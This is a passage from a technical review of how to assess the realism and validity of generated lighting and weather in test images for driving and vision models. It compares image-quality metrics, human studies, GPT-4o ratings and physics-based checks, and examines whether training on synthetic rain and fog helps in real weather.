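An editor might put a low sun on the left of the noon street but draw the woman's shadow pointing towards it. The shadow has ordinary darkness, edges and texture, so NIQE and BRISQUE give about the same result as for a correct shadow. Detecting the error requires relating the shadow to the woman and the sun, which may be hundreds of pixels apart. Inception's features cover the whole image, but the network was trained to name objects, and an object's name doesn't depend on the direction of its shadow. LPIPS compares the image with the noon photograph, but a correct evening shadow would also differ from that photograph. These scores have the same limitations with a reflection that has no lamp to produce it.

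An edited image can score better than the untouched photograph, as LightD's images often do on NIQE, but this is weak evidence that it looks realistic. SemanticAdv, another attack in the same tests, shifts the colours of the whole picture. In the test of BLIP's question answering on COCO, its pictures scored 5.660 on NIQE, better than both the originals and LightD's pictures. Yet Yang and colleagues write that the competing attacks usually produce unnatural colours and other flaws that people easily notice. NIQE is largely insensitive to colour because it works in greyscale.

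NIQE detects the kinds of damage it was designed for. Jadena, an attack that adds noise and changes the exposure, scored a poor 9.902 in the same test. NIQE is therefore useful for flagging damaged images, but a good score is weak evidence that the light is believable.

### Can a score predict a driving network's errors?

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, tested 13 image metrics, including FID but not NIQE, BRISQUE or LPIPS. They used pairs of simulated and real images of the same scenes, about 1,000 pairs for vehicle detection and 197 for lane keeping. They made the simulated images look more like photographs with two image translators, CycleGAN and pix2pix, then checked whether the metrics predicted how much a detector's or steering network's errors differed between the translated and real images. Nobody rated the images,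 so the study does not show how well the metrics match human judgement.

FID correlated with steering error at 0.64 but with detection error at only 0.24. Both figures are uncertain because FID gives one value per translator and each task had only six translators (two designs, each at three stages of training).

The existing metrics for single images were less consistent, with correlations between −0.45 and 0.45. A higher PSNR, meaning a closer pixel match, went with smaller steering errors on CycleGAN's images but larger detection errors on pix2pix's. The metric most like LPIPS, which also compares network features, had no correlation above 0.30 with the errors in either task.

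Lambertenghi and Stocco got better results with a metric that checks only the part of the scene that matters for the task. It compares where a segmentation network marks the road, or the vehicles, before and after translation. Its correlation with prediction error ranged from 0.31 to 0.44 for steering and from 0.15 to 0.57 for detection. Even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors. This kind of score suits the road filter of Baresi and colleagues, which has to detect whether the road has moved, but not whether a shadow is misplaced.

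### What people find in generated test images

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a test image as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. The paper distinguishes this from realism, since an altered picture of a dog may look fake and still clearly show a dog. Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs. The study had 220 participants, with two people classifying each image, and the results exclude images on which the two disagreed about validity.

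The study also tested two automatic validators. Each uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and rejects images that it rebuilds badly. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often, about 90% of the time, because people judged 819 of the 914 images valid, according to the published counts. Of the 95 images that people rejected, one validator also rejected 40 and the other 29.

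Changes in brightness caused some of the disagreement. The generator DeepXplore can brighten or darken a whole picture. The validators accepted only 35% of its handwritten digits because many had a grey background that never appears in the training set, while people accepted 81%. On ImageNet, the validators made the opposite error and accepted every picture from the generator Sinvad. People agreed with one another on ten of these pictures and accepted only six of them. The other four were incoherent mixtures of realistic-looking detail. Like NIQE, the validators responded to local detail and missed errors in the scene as a whole.

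A valid image can still have the wrong label. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. A classifier that correctly read the new digit would have been marked wrong. Sinvad changes the code that a generator turns into an image. TACTIC similarly changes a style vector, but changing a style vector is meant to keep the content the same.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) multiplies each latent code's distance from the average by a factor ψ, a remedy that might also help TACTIC. Two assessors accepted 11 of 25 generated digits (44%) without this change (ψ = 1) and 80% at ψ = 0.6. The result supports limiting the length of style vectors in a weather search, although digits are far simpler than streets.

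Diffusion models appear to preserve labels better. *DILLEMA* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a language model, and people found the original label preserved in 299 of 300 classification images. The sample came from all generated images, so the figure may be lower for those that caused errors. In driving scenes, the road was preserved in 98.9% of cases but pedestrians in 84.6%, or 11 of the 13 cases on which raters agreed. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a missing pedestrian invalidates a driving test.

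Discarding images that raters disagree on is a poor rule for relit images, because raters are most likely to disagree when a scene is too dark to make out. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead lets raters answer "unsure" and reports how often they do. It also measures visual quality separately from whether the image keeps its label, since a cartoon-like picture may still keep its label.

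Checking images by hand takes a lot of work, and *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) proposes active learning to reduce it. People label selected images, and a model is trained on those labels to classify the rest. The paper also measures how closely different image metrics match people's judgements of validity, on one industrial and one public dataset. A team could make the same comparison on its own relit images before relying on a metric.

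### GPT-4o as the judge

GPT-4o rated ITA's pictures on visual naturalness, physical consistency and "adversarial likelihood", or whether the picture looks like an attack. The published results combine all three in one number, so when optimised light lowers the rating, readers cannot tell whether the cause was an impossible shadow, a blurred texture or something that looked suspicious. Liu and colleagues do not report how GPT-4o's ratings compare with people's.

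*Advdreamer Unveils* (2025) does report such a comparison. Its attack, AdvDreamer, rotates, moves and resizes objects in a photograph but does not change the lighting. GPT-4o gives each picture a score from 0 to 4 for visual realism (clarity, colour and traces of an image generator) and another from 0 to 4 for physical plausibility (whether objects float and whether "the light and shadows are natural").

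On 175 images, GPT-4o's scores were within one point of people's in 65% of cases. This is weak agreement on a five-point scale, because two raters choosing scores at random would be that close 52% of the time. A rater who always answered 2 would be within a point of everyone who answered 1, 2 or 3. The overall agreement rate also doesn't show how often GPT-4o's remarks about shadows and other details are right. In one published example, it objected to a pillow that seemed to float but approved of the shadows from a lamp.

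AdvDreamer also trained a smaller network on 100,000 images that GPT-4o had rated and people had partly checked. Its agreement with people was 68%, which differed from GPT-4o's by about five images. It rated the test images in about 5 seconds, while GPT-4o took 4 minutes and people took 43 minutes, so it is fast enough to use during the search. In each round, the attack selects the most harmful candidates and keeps the half of them with the best naturalness scores. This should remove obvious failures, but it also favours pictures that the network scores too highly, so the final pictures' scores are not independent evidence of their realism.

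Using GPT-4o as the judge is also partly circular, because it is a vision-language model like those under attack. AdvDreamer's pictures fooled GPT-4o in 38% of cases, and a model that misidentifies an object may also misjudge whether its pose or lighting makes sense. If the judge and the target both miss the same kinds of impossible light, a search could find pictures that mislead the target and still look realistic to the judge. GPT-4o did rate ITA's optimised pictures lower than untouched photographs, so it detects some flaws. Researchers could test whether its judgement gets worse as attacks succeed by measuring its agreement with people separately on random and optimised pictures.

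### Setting the limit by what people tolerate

In 2020, a group led from the University of Toronto, including Hu and Salay, proposed a different limit in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. They argue that a vision system should tolerate any change to an image that people tolerate, and they specify separately how each output should respond. If a car moves to the left, for example, its label should stay the same but its bounding box should move with it.

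The demonstration used VSNR, a metric that estimates whether people can see a change, and had no human participants. For one street photograph, VSNR classed added noise with a variance of up to 0.067 as invisible. The detector YOLOv4 misclassified a sign as a traffic light at a variance of only 0.001.

Two years later, the group measured the limit with about 2,000 people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used this procedure:

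1. Apply one type of change, such as artificial frost, to 1,000 photographs, with randomly chosen settings.
2. Measure the size of each change as Δv = 1 − VIF, where VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the picture, count as 0.
3. Show each picture for 200 milliseconds and ask whether it contains a car. Five people judge each picture.
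4. Sort the pictures by Δv and find the level at which people become significantly less accurate than on the originals.

Up to a limit on the amount of change, a system must be as accurate on changed pictures as on the originals. That limit was 0.84 for frost on ImageNet photographs and 0.48 for random colour changes. A second requirement, which has its own limit and needs no correct labels, is that the system's answers stay the same as often as they do under the slightest changes.

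This limit gives a practical answer to the label-preservation problem. Within it, people recognise cars as well as they did before, so the original labels are still a fair standard. Beyond it, people make more mistakes too, so a system's errors do not count against the system. The limit applies only to the task people were given, so one set for spotting cars may be too loose for reading number plates.

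None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1% under noise within the limit, while the RLAT model's fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changed contrast. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 14 kinds of corruption, at levels from the original image to complete distortion, and found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown.

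The 2022 study included brightness and contrast but not rain, fog or relighting. VIF suits changes that amount to local fading plus noise, which describes thin fog fairly well but not a shadow moving across a car. The 2020 proposal leaves shadows that cover part of an object as an open question.

The limits are averages over random settings, so they may not hold for settings chosen by optimisation. If people recognise 97 of 100 cars at a certain Δv, a search may pick out the settings that hid the other three. Optimised pictures therefore need their own test with people, even when they fall within the limit. The limit also does not measure physical plausibility, since people can recognise a car under light that no lamp could produce.

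### Checks based on physics

Geometry can reveal some physical errors. When a scene has one small light source, a line in the image from a point on a shadow through the point that casts it passes through the light's position. The lines for the woman's head, the top of the stop sign and a lamp post must therefore meet at one point, which may lie outside the picture. If one line misses that point, the shadow is wrong, even if it looks natural. The check needs clearly matched points and doesn't work under an overcast sky. With several lamps, as in ITA, each shadow must first be matched to its lamp.

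Light direction can be tested by estimating the lighting's spherical harmonics coefficients separately from two faces or other matte objects. The two estimates should agree if the light is distant and neither object is in shadow. For a nearby lamp, a depth map can be used to check whether the light falls off with the square of the distance. Both checks rely on shapes estimated from the photograph, so a mismatch may come from errors in those shapes rather than from the lighting.

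Fog is easier to check, because the tester already has the clear photograph. Rearranging the fog equation gives the density at each pixel:

β = −ln((I − A) / (J − A)) / d

Here I is the foggy brightness, J is the clear brightness and A is the airlight. For the neighbouring pixels on the dark wall in the earlier example, the formula gives densities of 0.01 and 0.05 per metre, which are too far apart for real fog. The check fails where the clear brightness is close to the airlight, because the formula then divides by almost zero. It also requires a good estimate of the distance d.

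Neither ITA nor LightD reports checking shadows, light direction or depth in its finished images. The closest equivalents in other studies limit what the search can choose. Lyu and colleagues penalise unusual lighting coefficients, and Gao and colleagues smooth their haze. These limits do not test whether the final image is physically correct, and such a test matters most when a neural network generates the image. AutoWeather4D's lidar comparison does examine finished images, but it tests vehicle positions rather than light, and users chose the weather instead of a search finding it.

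## Comparison with real bad weather, and training on generated conditions

A generated image of rain can pass every check on its appearance and still be a poor test if the models that fail on it are not the ones that fail in real rain. Researchers can use photographs of real bad weather to compare how models fail on generated and real weather, or to measure whether training a model on generated weather improves its performance in real weather.

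### Rendered rain, learned rain and real rain

Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, added rain to driving photographs in three ways. One uses the physical renderer from Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, which simulates falling drops at a rainfall rate the user sets in millimetres per hour. At 50 millimetres per hour, only about 1.2% of the drops cover a whole pixel or more. The renderer draws these as streaks and the rest as a veil that thickens with distance, much as in the fog equation.

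The second method is a CycleGAN trained on clear and rainy photographs from nuScenes. It adds the wet road and grey sky that the renderer leaves out, but it can't control the amount of rain. It also blurs the whole picture, probably because many of its rainy training photographs had drops on the lens. In one example, it adds the reflection of a pole to a street that has no pole. The third method applies the CycleGAN, then draws the physical rain on top.

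In one study, 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs scored 0.77, CycleGAN 0.68, the combination 0.52 and the renderer 0.44. People evidently care more about a wet street than about correct reflections. But each method supplied only six pictures, and the renderer's rain scored 0.57 in the 2019 study, which included no CycleGAN pictures.

The methods rank differently by their effect on vision systems. YOLOv2, an object detector, had a mean average precision (mAP) of 32.5 on clear nuScenes photographs and 16.3 on rainy ones. This score has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. Rendered rain at 200 millimetres per hour, a violent storm, lowered the score less than real rain did, from 34.6 to 20.4. The combined method at half that rate lowered it to 7.5. Real rain raised the error of a network that estimates distances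 by 19%. CycleGAN's pictures also raised it only slightly, but the renderer's heaviest rain tripled it.

Part of the mismatch comes from the real photographs, which Tremblay and colleagues describe as dark and gloomy, with blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain. The renderer instead adds rain streaks to a dry street. No one measured how hard it was raining when the photographs were taken, so the renderer can't be set to match. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that a nominal rate is not enough to validate a rain test. It says testers should compare the simulated rain itself with real rain, and also check that a perception system's scores follow the same pattern in both.

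Rendered rain also changed how the models ranked. ESPNet, a segmentation network, was among the top three of six in clear weather but lost 85% of its score and came last in rain of 200 millimetres per hour. Tremblay and colleagues tested only one segmentation network in real rain, on 25 photographs, so their study cannot show whether real rain reorders the models in the same way.

### Do the same models fail?

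Answering that takes many models and a labelled collection of real bad weather. The usual choice is *ACDC* (2021), a set of driving scenes recorded in Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and at night, with views of the same scenes in normal conditions. Its developers kept only the stretches where the bad weather was intense, so it is a harsher test than a typical wet day. Each recording has only one adverse condition, so *ACDC* can't confirm Li and colleagues' finding that vehicle detectors fail at certain mixtures of fog and low light. They mention another collection, CATS-V2V, with ten drives at each of ten places in varying weather and light, which might suit that purpose better.

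Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, scored segmentation networks on ACDC and on clear street photographs with 15 scripted corruptions. They then computed the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if they rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The average score over all corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the ACDC score. For single corruptions the results were uneven:

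| Scripted corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The brightness result is expected, since the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. More surprisingly, pasting a picture of frost over the scene predicts performance in real fog better than scripted fog does. Scripted snow predicts well even though Agnihotri and colleagues admit that it looks different from real snow to a person. A high correlation may therefore be weak evidence that the generated weather is realistic, because some networks are better than others and almost any damage to the picture might reveal that.

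We can separate the two explanations by checking how well scores on ordinary clear photographs already predict scores in bad weather. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested this baseline in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, using 40 segmentation networks trained only on clear European streets. They generated images by training a version of Stable Diffusion to draw a street from a map of labels, then adding "in night" or "in snow" to the prompt. The map supplies the correct answers, and the generator needs no further training on bad weather.

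| Source of generated images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| TSIT, a translation network trained on real bad weather | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – |
| Physical fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 |

These are correlations with scores on ACDC. At night, the correlation for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more than twice that for clear photographs, so the generated night images provide information that daylight scores do not. In fog, clear photographs predict about as well as that model's images, so the generated fog adds little. The physical simulator's 0.82 is far above the 0.349 for scripted fog in the later study. The two studies tested different sets of networks, but one would expect this gap if fog has to thicken with distance to be useful.

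This is the best evidence that generated weather can rank models correctly. It doesn't show that the scores themselves are right, because a generator that halved every network's score would leave the correlation unchanged. It also doesn't show whether a network fails on the same objects in generated and real images. Every network was tested under the same random conditions, whereas an attack such as ITA or TACTIC finds a different condition for each model. A model's score under attack therefore depends partly on how well the search went. One could run such a search against all 40 networks and correlate the results with ACDC, but neither study does.

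*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) makes a closer comparison for darkness. The experimenters paired photographs of pedestrians in good light with photographs of others in low light. They then darkened the well-lit photographs to match, editing the camera's raw data and adding the sensor noise that occurs in real darkness. A person detector scored about the same on the real and synthetic dark pictures, but its scores differed under a stricter rule that counts only boxes overlapping the correct one by at least 80%. The synthetic pictures are therefore good enough to test whether a detector finds a person, but perhaps not to test how precisely it places the box.

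Matching the look of real weather is an easier standard to meet. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, sets the strength of its rain and snow so that two image statistics for each fall within the range of real photographs. The paper states that this does not test whether the ranking of models carries over to real weather. Ruck and colleagues had a jury of three vision-language models judge edited photographs. In most conditions, the jury accepted the best editors' pictures about as often as real bad-weather photographs, or more often, but Ruck and colleagues did not run a detector on the edited pictures.

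### What training on generated rain adds

Tremblay and colleagues also trained their networks further on 1,000 photographs with added rain. They began with light rain and increased it to 100 millimetres per hour, because training from scratch on heavy or randomly varied rain did not converge. The table gives the results on real photographs. A lower depth error is better.

| Further training | Detection, clear | Detection, real rain | Depth error, real rain |
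|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 16.3 | 3.53 |
| Rendered rain | 33.5 | 19.7 | 3.54 |
| CycleGAN | 32.3 | 18.1 | 3.40 |
| Combined | 30.6 | 19.7 | 3.29 |
| None, but a network removes the rain first | 32.6 | 18.3 | 3.09 |

Training on rendered rain recovered 3.4 of the 16.2 points that the detector had lost in real rain. Training on CycleGAN's pictures, which people found the most realistic, recovered only 1.8. For depth estimation, the methods rank differently again, and removing the rain beforehand worked better than any of the training. Segmentation rose from 18.7 to 25.6 with rendered rain, but this was measured on those same 25 photographs. In the 2019 study, a different detector improved from 10.1 to 11.6 in real rain. Tremblay and colleagues call the improvements "still quite modest", which seems fair.

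### Training against the worst generated condition

All of this training used rain that the researchers chose. Around 2020, three groups tried the adversarial version, in which the search from the attacks runs inside the training loop. The network's weights w should

minimise the average over (x, y) of max over c in C of loss(model_w(G(x, c)), y)

After each inner search finds a condition c, the outer step adjusts the weights to handle it. Random augmentation replaces the inner search with a random draw. The groups differ mainly in how they obtain the generator G and the set of conditions C.

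Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, used StyleGAN, a face generator whose internal code has a coarse part that controls features such as pose and a fine part that mainly controls colour. They assumed that the fine part does not affect the label. Their method, AdvMix, finds a code that reproduces the training photograph, keeps its coarse part and searches for the fine part that most increases the classifier's error. The search starts from five randomly drawn fine parts and stays close to each, which keeps it near those that StyleGAN normally produces. TACTIC's published method has no comparable restriction.

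Robey and colleagues used MUNIT to learn G from unpaired photographs, which makes c a style vector. They compared three ways of choosing c. Model-based data augmentation trains on several random styles. Model-based robust training draws several random styles and keeps the one with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training uses the gradient to find a harmful style. All three also train on the original photographs.

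Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, required matched pairs, such as one room photographed under two lights. A conditional variational autoencoder learns to turn the first photograph into the second with the help of a short code z. The permitted changes to a photograph x are then

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

that is, everything the generator g can make from x with a code no longer than ε. Wong and Kolter want this set to have two properties. It should contain a close match for each real changed photograph, and it should give such photographs a high probability. They prove that training the autoencoder well enough bounds the error on both counts.

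Neither property holds in reverse. The set must contain the real lights, but it may also include lights that no lamp could produce, and the inner search can select one of those.

Their main experiment used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lights. The task was to label the material at every pixel. The table's middle column gives accuracy on real photographs under varied light, and the last column gives accuracy under the worst generated light a search found at the largest ε.

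| Training | Real photographs | Worst generated light |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| Random generated lights | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst-case generated lights | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Real photographs under all lights | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Compared with training on random lights from the same generator, training on the worst case added almost 11 points against the generated attack but only 0.2 points on real photographs. A network trained on real photographs under all the lights did better on real photographs than either. Judged only by the last column, the adversarially trained network would wrongly appear to be the best prepared for changing light.

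### Random draws against optimised ones

The next table makes the same comparison for the other two methods, giving accuracy on real photographs in per cent. The first four rows come from Robey and colleagues, who sorted photographs by brightness or contrast, trained models on the low group and tested them on the high one. The last row shows results for AdvMix on one facial attribute.

| Test | No generated images | Random | Hardest of several random | Gradient search |
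|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, bright | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| House numbers, high contrast | 55.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| Traffic signs, bright | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| Traffic signs, high contrast | 44.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| Smiling or not | 90.2 | 90.4 | – | 92.3 |

For the house numbers and traffic signs, most of the gain usually comes from training on any images of the new condition. Keeping the hardest of several random styles changes the result by about two points at most. The gradient search does clearly better on bright traffic signs but 14 to 19 points worse in the other three rows. On house numbers, more gradient steps tended to make the trained network worse. Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps find more challenging conditions. Another possibility is that they find more of MUNIT's defects, and training goes into coping with those.

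They also report large gains in snow, haze and rain, but software added that weather to the photographs, as it did in their ImageNet tests. Their results are therefore evidence about real changes in brightness and contrast, not about real weather. They also saved their generator, MUNIT, at eight stages of its training, from 10 steps to 4,000, and classifiers trained with the later versions were more robust.

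AdvMix provides the best evidence for optimised conditions. It beat random mixing on all four facial attributes that Gowal and colleagues tested, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. In a second experiment that suggests why, they trained StyleGAN on coloured digits, 99.9% of them red, so random mixing almost never drew green or blue. A simple classifier trained with random mixing was right on 54% of test digits with evenly balanced colours, compared with 85% for AdvMix. When the colours were balanced from the start, random mixing did slightly better, with 89%. A search is therefore useful when a harmful condition is real but rare in the generator's output. Heavy snow in a collection of mostly mild winters might be such a case, though the experiment involved only digits.

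If training on generated images improves accuracy on real photographs, the generated images share useful features with real ones, but the conditions they show may still be impossible. Gowal and colleagues point out that some of the most successful kinds of augmentation blend two photographs or paste part of one into another. The results often mean nothing to a person, yet networks trained on them are among the most accurate. An improvement after training on optimised rain therefore does not show that such rain ever falls, still less that the single worst condition from a search could occur. Showing that a condition could occur takes a direct attempt to reproduce it, like the test with the bulb on a robot arm.

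### Driving studies since then

The adversarial version has not become standard in driving. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* still presented it with MUNIT in 2025. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) proposes training a network to represent lighting explicitly alongside the content, whereas the earlier methods taught networks to ignore it. The driving studies below use weather that people chose or drew at random, so their gains are evidence for augmentation but not for optimised conditions.

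Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, replayed simulated traffic in clear and bad weather to obtain matched pairs, and used a diffusion model to make some of the pictures more realistic. They trained a translation network on the pairs and applied it to real clear photographs from ACDC. A segmentation network then trained on the clear originals plus the generated versions. Its mean IoU on real photographs was as follows:

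| Training set | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Plus simple edits | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Plus simple edits and generated weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Plus real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 |

Shapiro and colleagues report an overall gain of 1.39 points over training on clear photographs alone, and 2.67 at night. But their final training set also contains the simple edits, such as changes of colour, blur and overlays. Compared with those edits alone, adding the generated weather changed the results in fog, rain, snow and darkness by about half a point or less, and not always for the better. Nearly all of its extra benefit was in clear weather. Real bad-weather photographs helped in every adverse condition, most of all in snow, where they added 5.6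 points.

Other work is more favourable to generators. In their review of earlier studies, Ruck and colleagues cite one in which driving scenes from the image generator Midjourney improved detection in real bad weather, while simple overlays did little or made it worse. They cite another in which style transfer beat both formulas and GANs. Such comparisons depend heavily on the baseline, since carefully tuned simple edits are harder to beat than crude ones. They also depend on the test images. For instance, Attaoui and colleagues' large gain from retraining on scenes from a GAN-enhanced simulator was on fair-weather photographs.

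Fog has produced the clearest failures. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built a physical fog simulator and used a training set of 270,000 driving photographs. People preferred its pictures to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. But a detector trained first on this fog and then on real fog at the usual learning rate did worse than one trained on real fog alone. Mohamed and Huang conclude that the detector had retained patterns it had learned from the synthetic pictures. With a learning rate ten times higher, which lets training on real photographs overwrite more of the earlier training, it outperformed the detector trained on real fog alone by at most 1.2 points of mAP.

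Variety helped more than quantity in the synthetic part of the study. Detectors trained on a mixture of fog densities did about as well with three quarters of the pictures as detectors trained on the full set at one density. This supports training on many plausible conditions, which random sampling makes easy.

*From Filters to VLMs* (2025) tested networks and filters that remove fog from images before they reach a detector. In ACDC's real fog, a network trained on synthetic fog lowered the detector's score from 37.3 on the original foggy images to 35.6. According to the paper, the network overfitted to synthetic fog that was too uniform. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because an older filter that uses a fixed statistical rule showed the same pattern. It raised the score slightly in synthetic fog, from 23.0 to 23.7, and lowered it to 35.1 in real fog.
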